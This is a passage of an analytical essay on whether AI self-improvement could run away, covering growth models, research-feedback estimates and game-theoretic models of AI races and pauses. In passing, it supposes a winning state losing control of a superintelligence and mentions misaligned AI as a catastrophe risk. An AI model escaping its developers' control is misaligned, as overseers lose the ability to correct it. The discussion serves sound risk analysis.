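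The date of the explosion depends on how far β lies above 1, so when β is close to 1, a small error in β changes the date a lot. If β is 1.1, the curve becomes infinite after 20 years. If it is 1.15, this happens after 13 years, and if it is 1.05, after 40. If β is 1, the curve never becomes infinite.

### Why no real quantity becomes infinite

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field believes the predicted infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reads it as a sign that the model must fail before that date, which is also the best way to read von Foerster's population curve. He traces the problem to the equation's assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, developers build a system, use it to build the next one, and so on. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

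If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many of them fit between now and any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite, however large the gains. The total can reach infinity in a finite period only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into it. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AI designers run on the computers they design, so each doubling of computer speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. But a round that requires a new chip factory can't be shorter than the time needed to build and equip one.

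Ord proves that the length of each round of improvement matters much more than how much the round raises intelligence. Suppose round n takes 1/n of a year. Infinitely many such rounds take forever, so intelligence stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by an enormous factor. If round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, all the rounds finish in a finite time, and intelligence becomes infinite even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

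Growth can also accelerate for ever without becoming infinite on any date. If an index grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, it grows faster than any exponential but is still finite every month. The simple equation cannot represent this case, because under a power law any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite within a finite time.

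Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Capability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As machines took over more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time and growth would accelerate. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off near some ceiling. The ceiling might come from the best possible algorithms for silicon chips, from a lack of training data in some fields, or from weaknesses in the AI that started the process, so it could be well below the limits of intelligence.

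Growth in the fast phase can still be rapid. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed delay before improvements take effect keeps capability from reaching infinity in their models. They also calculated that with a three-month delay and moderately strong feedback, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system at ten times its original capability would reach a hundred times the original in about six months and ten thousand times in about a year.

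### Whether the problems get harder

In 1998 Hanson disputed the assumption that turns Good's idea into an explosion, which is that an AI that makes itself 1 per cent smarter will find the next 1 per cent just as hard as the first, and so achieve it faster. He argued that a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too.

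In the debate that followed, which Finney and colleagues preserve, Hanson added that economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become vastly faster without much change in growth. The speed of the brains or computers doing the thinking therefore seemed a poor guide to the speed of progress. Finney's reply, which nobody could test in 1998, was that computers still did too little of the world's total thinking to matter, and that their effect might appear once they passed some threshold.

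Economists have since confirmed that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that maintaining the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors would slow if the number of researchers stayed constant.

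This does not refute the runaway claim, because a runaway would not have a constant number of researchers. When software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. In the standard economic model of research, one number, λ, measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and another, which we can call d, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the number of copies rises in step with efficiency, then

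β = 1 + λ − d.

Progress accelerates if extra labour helps more than growing difficulty hurts, meaning the ratio λ/d is above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warn that the data are limited and the models simplified.

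Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues' own central values are λ = 1.40 and d = 1.01, which makes β 1.39. If software quality first takes 4.5 months to double, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then about eleven times as fast as at the start. The value of λ is surprisingly high. Economists usually assume that λ is at or below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. Setting λ to 1 and leaving d unchanged would make β 0.99, and there would be no explosion. That calculation is a little unfair, since anyone who estimated a lower λ from the same history would probably estimate a lower d as well. But it shows that a β that looks safely above 1 can fall below it when one assumption changes.

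One of the estimates behind these figures has a 90 per cent range for λ/d of 0.73 to 2.09, which allows for both a slowdown and a violent explosion. Li and colleagues took a spread of values matching that range and found a 74 per cent chance that feedback is strong enough for an explosion. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and assume that AI has already taken over all of the research.

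The philosopher David Thorstad makes the broadest case against runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its philosophical defenders have not given the strong evidence it needs. He cites the growing difficulty of research, bottlenecks, physical limits, and a pattern in which exponential growth in computer power has produced only steady gains, for example in chess.

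The chess example depends on how chess ability is measured. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points each year multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor each year. The same progress is linear in Elo points (β = 0) and exponential in odds (β = 1). Thorstad's pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But anyone who asserts an explosion must also defend a value of β on a scale that matters. The relevant scale is presumably the speed at which a system can do AI research, because that speed affects how quickly AI improves. Thorstad is right that nobody had measured it when Good and Vinge wrote, and his demand for evidence still stands.

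### Waiting for experiments

The philosopher Max More, who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, was sure that someone would build human-level AI but doubted that much more intelligent machines would quickly follow. He argued that the world already had many human-level minds, and that its cognitive scientists had not managed to make themselves much smarter. A faster mind, he added, would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies, which had taken decades to get visible productivity gains from computers. He expected a surge that might take years or decades.

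More's argument applies better to AI's effects on the economy than to AI research. An AI can improve a training program without persuading other companies to reorganise. Its experiments run on computers, and many finish in hours. This is why recent work concentrates on a "software-only" explosion, in which algorithms improve rapidly while the stock of chips stays fixed. But experiments still need computing power, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

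Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily a laboratory can replace computing power with research labor. If σ is above 1, more and better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less, and a software-only intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as research went on. In that case, human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

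They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a firm that can easily substitute computing for staff will shift strongly towards computing. On this test σ was 2.58, so chips would not be much of a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growing size of AI models. Researchers may have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest current model, and the cost of such a test has risen faster than wages. When they counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

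The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing from only one company for one year, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption more or less fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. The answer may depend on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, and the laboratories probably know more about that than they publish.

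The tasks that AI cannot do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. It lets the same chips supply more research work, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because research needs all its tasks done, extra work on the automated ones helps less and less while people are still doing the rest. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how fast the human share shrinks as well as on how fast AI becomes more efficient. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

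Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that many small frictions, rather than a single bottleneck, will slow progress. On this view, AI becomes central to AI development, but the more agents a laboratory puts on a problem, the more they repeat one another's work, and progress looks closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. This amounts to a guess that λ, which a laboratory could measure, is low.

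### What the measurements show

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

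A β above 1 would produce shorter doubling times, but they have other possible causes. AI companies also spent far more on chips and staff in these years, and acceleration that depends on ever larger investments is not self-sustaining. Ord also objects that the measure behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. A system that gets 90 per cent of its hours of work right fails about every ten hours. At 99 per cent it fails about every hundred hours, and at 99.9 per cent every thousand. The horizon would go to infinity as the system approached perfect reliability on this kind of task, even if it remained poor at learning new things or having original ideas. METR also cannot use these tasks to follow the trend much further, because the longest take humans only 16 hours.

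The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. According to Epoch's September 2026 figures, it had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore sped up once and then kept a steady pace while AI began to do much of the programming at AI companies. The change in 2024 probably had another cause, because AI did very little research then. Whitfill and Wu treat its contribution before 2025 as zero, though they consider 2024 a borderline case. The scale also has no natural unit, so 15 points at the top may represent a much bigger advance than 15 points lower down.

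Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company says that AI already speeds up its work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

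The share of research work that AI does is different from the resulting gain in speed. Suppose research is a chain of tasks, AI does 26 per cent of them (measured by the time they used to take) instantly, and people do the rest as before. Research then takes 74 per cent as long, so it runs 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent, research would run five times as fast. Writing code was never 80 per cent of AI research, so the first of Anthropic's figures implies a gain much smaller than fivefold. The same caution applies to OpenAI's figure for agent runtime, which Li and colleagues describe as an indicator of activity, not an estimate of research labour.

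Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring R3. They study a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner. They express each step as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent, and multiply the elasticities together. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The total corresponds to β. In a hypothetical example, a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up the search by 1.2 per cent, so the loop contributes 0.6. With a direct effect of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and the process slows unless someone adds more people or chips.

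They measured capability with Epoch's index and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimated the actual gain at around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work. So in September 2026 the feedback was about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be, but it had been strengthening.

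This is evidence against a runaway now, but only weak evidence about the next few years. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers may misjudge their own speed, and faster engineers do not always produce faster research. The feedback could pass the threshold as AI takes on more kinds of work, or weaken as shortages of chips, data or electricity begin to matter. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the information that would help most: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI.

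### How early anyone could tell

If a runaway began, the amount of warning that the ideal observer of Li and colleagues got would depend on the size of the improvements. In the table, her permitted chance of error is again 5 per cent, β is 1.39, and the initial pace is equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The counts are exact, so the 10 per cent case needs 30 improvements, whereas the approximate formula gives 29.

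| Effect of each improvement on ability | Improvements needed | Expected time until then | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer gets more warning if AI improves in small steps. If each improvement shortens the waits between improvements by only an eighth as much, she needs to see roughly four times as many before she notices the explosion. Together they add up to about half the progress, so the explosion has not gone as far by then. If AI advances by a few big breakthroughs, she may be sure of what is happening only in the last days.

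The ideal observer also has advantages that no real observer would have. She watches from the beginning, and she knows the initial rate of progress and exactly how strong any acceleration would be. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if she also had to estimate the initial rate. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

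Even if people became certain that an explosion was coming, it might be too late to prepare for it. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. If each improvement doubles ability, people would have to start preparing while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. In the example, doublings take 4.5 months at the outset, so the deadline for starting has passed before the first observation. People would therefore have to prepare such a response without knowing whether there will be an explosion.

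An alternative is to measure the causes of acceleration instead of waiting for the effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics, which is the average number of people one patient infects. For AI, the corresponding number is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI development could pass this point before anyone saw an acceleration, and investment could also make development very fast before it reached this point.

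Ord doubts that measurements like these can settle whether growth will go to infinity, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and a measurement covers only the part that has already happened. A value above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but returns may fall later, and a value below 1 may rise. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence. A lower limit on these times would show roughly where the acceleration has to stop.

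### What a runaway would mean for prediction

Most of these models describe a different explosion from the one Vinge feared. In them, efficiency grows, so the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher, or faster ones. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence properly. In Vinge's terms, a labour explosion would produce a vast workforce of weakly superhuman minds, while the premise that humans cannot model better minds (U3) requires strongly superhuman ones. The workforce might well try to create minds that are better in kind, but we can't tell from the equations whether it would succeed.

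The date of a runaway would be hard to predict because the data are noisy and small errors in β move the date by years. Forecasters would have this problem even if they understood every mind involved, so it does not support Vinge's argument that superhuman thought makes the future unpredictable.

Faster progress alone would undermine forecasts more than infinite progress would. Ord considers an AI that makes research ten times as fast and never accelerates further. Each year would then bring a decade of progress without an explosion, and forecasts would go out of date correspondingly sooner wherever society kept up with the laboratories. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might improve rapidly at the narrow skills that speed up AI research and much more slowly at the broad ones that matter to the economy. Forecasts about AI laboratories would then go out of date long before forecasts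 about hospitals or schools.

If AI capability reached a ceiling, forecasting might become easier again. Technology would change more slowly, and people would have time to observe how the new machines behave. Forecasting could then be hardest during the period of fastest change. Later events might still be hard to predict, but the reason would be the kind of minds in charge rather than the pace of change.

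Developers' choices would also influence whether a runaway happens. Li and colleagues considered what would happen if developers moved a growing share of their AI workforce from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety research. With Chan and colleagues' central values, moving 47 per cent by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85 per cent by the time it is a thousand times as capable, would turn the runaway into ordinary exponential growth. Moving a constant share would only delay the runaway. Forecasting a runaway therefore requires forecasting these choices. A developer that diverts most of its AI workforce will fall behind rivals that do not.

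## Whether competition rules out stopping: game theory and simulations

A developer that slows down while its rivals press on is in the position that Vinge thought would defeat any attempt to stop. His inevitability argument, set out earlier as I1 to I4, holds that somebody will always take the next advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. For competition to rule out stopping, C1 and C2 below must hold, and so must at least one of C3 and C4:

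- C1 (payoffs). Each party that could build superhuman intelligence does better by racing than by holding back, whatever the others do.
- C2 (number). There are at least two such parties, and no single authority decides for all of them.
- C3 (detection). The others cannot discover that a party is racing in time to respond.
- C4 (enforcement). Even if they discover it, they cannot make racing cost more than it brings.

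The conclusion depends mainly on C1. Secrecy and weak treaties are dangerous only if somebody wants to race. If every party prefers to hold back as long as the others do, they can all hold back without a treaty. Vinge expected progress to continue however much governments feared the singularity, but a government's payoffs depend on how much it fears each outcome, so strong enough fear would make C1 false.

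### A race between two states

Suppose two states can build superhuman intelligence. If both hold back, each gets 4. The winner of a race gets 10 and the loser −5. A catastrophe costs each of them 50, and it happens with probability r whenever anyone races. If both race, each wins half the time. The expected payoffs to one state are:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | −5 − 45r |
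| It races | 10 − 60r | 2.5 − 52.5r |

A state that races alone gains 10 with probability 1 − r and loses 50 with probability r, so its expected payoff is 10 − 60r. This is more than 4 if r is below 0.10. If the other state is racing, joining in is always better, because the danger already exists and joining gives a chance of winning.

| r | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back against a racer | Both race |
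|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 7 | −7.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.20 | 4 | −2 | −14 | −8 |

When r is 0.05, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. C1 holds, and two rational governments each end up with a payoff slightly below zero when they could have had 4 each by holding back. When r is 0.20, it is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise races. Both holding back is now a stable outcome, but so is both racing.

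*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates the probability of catastrophe at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. This threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is, both measured from the situation in which nobody builds anything. In the example above, winning gains 6 and catastrophe loses 54, nine times as much, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 per cent. The AI executives Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so on the nine-to-one ratio they should see an assurance game.

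Whether they do depends on what they hope to gain. One reader replied that superintelligence might let the person deciding live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thought winning was as good as catastrophe is bad would want to race alone at any risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Nobody can look up these values, and the numbers in the table are invented too. The arithmetic still shows that rivalry alone doesn't determine which game the states are in.

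### Trust and inspection

In the assurance game each state has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability it gives to the other's holding back. Holding back is then the better choice if

p > 5(1 − r)/(1 + 35r).

At r = 0.15, a state needs to be 68 per cent confident that its rival will stop before it is better off stopping too. The confidence needed falls to 50 per cent at r = 0.20 and 14 per cent at r = 0.50. If the loser of a race got −20 instead of −5, the game would still change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at r = 0.10, but the confidence needed at r = 0.20 would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. So the LessWrong post is right that fear of a rival's victory cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still cause a race.

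The two states may also disagree about r. If one thinks it is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.20, the first will race, and the second will race too because holding back would no longer avoid the danger. Even two states that both think r is 0.20 may race if each suspects that the other's estimate is lower.

Trust is harder when there are more parties. For a state to have even odds that ten independent rivals will all hold back, it must be about 93 per cent sure that each one will. C2 contributes this part of the inevitability claim, and the problem would be less serious if only two or three parties were able to compete.

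Inspection can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the states have agreed to hold back, and inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to join the race on equal terms. At r = 0.05, cheating is worth 7 to a state that escapes detection and −0.125 to one that doesn't, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 42 per cent. At r = 0, where nobody fears a catastrophe, the chance must exceed 80 per cent. The threat to race in response is believable because racing is already the best reply to a state that races.

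All this assumes that the response to cheating comes in time. If the cheat's head start leaves it with a 75 per cent chance of winning, inspectors must catch it at least 84 per cent of the time to deter it. If the chance is 79 per cent or more, no amount of inspection is enough. Runaway AI progress would therefore make an agreement much harder to keep, since a few months' lead could become decisive.

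Vinge could answer that governments face a series of small decisions, each with its own advantage, rather than one big one. But dividing a race into steps does not by itself change whether it is worth running. If each of twenty steps brought a twentieth of the gain and roughly a twentieth of the danger, a state that would refuse the whole race should refuse each step. Vinge's argument works if most of the gains come early and the danger comes in a late step that nobody recognises. It also works if leaders dismiss a 1 per cent risk each time and fail to notice that twenty such risks combine to about 18 per cent. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses a series of race games for RAND, an American research organisation, and concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

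### How much safety a racer gives up

Racers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, succeeding with probability s and causing a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

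If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

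Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that the spread in skill is twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
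| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

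The three researchers were surprised that information did harm. When all the teams have full information, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. If the lead is 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Teams with no information cannot react to a close race in this way.

This is compatible with the case for inspection, which relies on a different kind of information. Knowing how close a rival is makes a state cut corners, but a state can hold back if it knows that its rival is doing the same. A real inspector would find it difficult to report that a rival is holding back without revealing something about how close it is.

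The model cannot show that nobody will stop, because it gives the teams no option to stop. One team always builds the AI, and only how carefully it does so can vary. The model supports the claim that competition makes people build superhuman intelligence more dangerously than they would like, which is weaker than Vinge's claim.

### Models in which states can pause

Several newer models, in which the players are states instead of teams, give opposite results on whether a pause is possible. Much of the disagreement comes from which goals the players can have in each model.

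*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this definition, any state that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure, so every state cuts safety to the minimum, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The result is almost automatic because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both sides. The paper omits one on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. Governments do neglect distant dangers. If the two states in the earlier example gave catastrophe half its weight, each would want to race alone at any r below 17 per cent instead of 10. That makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, but a high enough risk of catastrophe would still end the dilemma.

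*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster, the countries tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite the title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only for some values of the benefit and the perceived risk. Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one of the countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they study how fast AGI comes, not whether it does.

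Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask directly when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. Between equal rivals, racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. (This assumes that a lead or a burst of speed counts for a lot; the model has a setting for how much luck matters.) The cost of catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely. With a winner-takes-all prize, except where the table states otherwise, their formulas give:

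| Situation | Both race if the cost is | In between | Both pause if the cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: either, depending on trust | above 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, with more luck | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: either, depending on trust | above 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, a smaller prize (0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: either, depending on trust | above 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses, the other races | above 3.6 |

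The last row shows a danger that is not visible in the symmetrical example. A leader who is confident of winning can accept a pause, but the pause gives the laggard a chance it would not otherwise have. In the other rows, there is a wide range in which both states would keep to a pause if each expected the other to do so, and would race if they didn't.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher. They cite warnings from researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI a risk to humanity, and a 2023 declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but the threshold depends on what a government would give up, which the evidence doesn't measure. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

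A bigger difficulty is what "pause" means in the model's formulas. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full value of a safe superintelligence. The model's "moratorium" is therefore a slower and completely safe way of building superintelligence. The result counts against the idea that competition prevents all delay, but it doesn't show whether states could give up superintelligence for good.

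Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume, as people who favour a race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make the race self-defeating. A state about to lose might go to war, the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, and the concentration of power could undermine liberal democracy in the winning country. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

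In the two-state example, this means r includes the chance of war as well as the chance that the machine itself does the damage. That is a good reason to think r is higher than engineers' estimates suggest. But a decisive advantage also makes it worse to be the only state that held back, so each side needs to trust the other more. Katzke and Futerman have a strong case that the military advantage makes cooperation rational, but it also makes cooperation fragile.

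### People playing the race

Models assume that players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead observed people's choices in an online experiment. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round. The company ahead at the end got 100 points, or each company got 50 if they tied.

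The winner could then lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in two-thirds of rounds had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

The two researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe less often than people facing 60 per cent. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Participants chose Unsafe frequently in every group.

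In later, exploratory analyses of 338participants, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. This is the study's most useful result, and it is what one would expect in an assurance game. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causes.

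The rules also favoured racing more than they might appear to. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, because choosing Unsafe once brings only a 10 per cent risk. Few real advantages come with so little risk. The players also couldn't sign an agreement, and each player's carelessness could harm only that player, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a catastrophe would hit both sides.

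*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than those of human players, which is a reason to be careful when drawing conclusions from simulations that use models in place of governments.

Role-playing exercises allow the diplomacy that the experiment left out. In *Intelligence Rising*, people play governments and technology companies over several simulated years, and they can negotiate, spy on one another and break their promises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players often had trouble making them last. People concerned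 about AI risk designed the games, and there was no comparison group, so we can't infer from the facilitators' observations how often real agreements would fail. The observations do show that players under competitive pressure think of stopping and sometimes try it.

### The case for determinism

The models treat each race as a separate event with known players. A defender of Vinge can argue that, over a longer period, competitive pressure persists even as the players change. Technological determinism, the view that human choices do little to change the course of technology, comes in stronger and weaker forms.

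The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a careful version of this argument, based on selection between societies, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies that adopt technologies that make them richer or militarily stronger tend to conquer others, outgrow them or be copied by them. People may choose freely at every point, and some societies may refuse a useful technology for generations. But over a long period and a large area, most of the societies that remain will be ones that accepted it.

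This supports I3, the premise that at least one unbound party will always take the advantage, without requiring anyone to be greedy or afraid. It is strongest where many independent societies compete hard for a long time. It is weaker for a technology that might destroy whoever adopts it, because selection does not favour societies that wipe themselves out. Selection is also slow and depends on differences between societies, so it could not act against a restraint that every major power accepted. With only two or three competitors in AI, there may be enough rivalry to make each of them anxious, but too few of them for selection to produce a predictable result.

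Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Like Vinge's claim, the conjecture is conditional. Fisher and Severini point out that in a 2009 essay, Bostrom also made a posthuman future conditional on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

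Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Bostrom concluded from it that if people will eventually get every capability, they should try to get the protective ones before the dangerous ones. He calls this differential technological development. A strict determinist could not accept this advice, because it assumes that people can influence the order.

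The strongest recent statement of the case for inevitability is *The future of AI is already written*, a 2025 essay by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. It argues that people discover technologies more than they choose them. As evidence, it says that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently once the prerequisites are in place, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same institutions and tools. The essay concludes that the economy will be fully automated whatever anyone decides, because full automation would be so productive, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it. Mechanize would profit if others believed this, which is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

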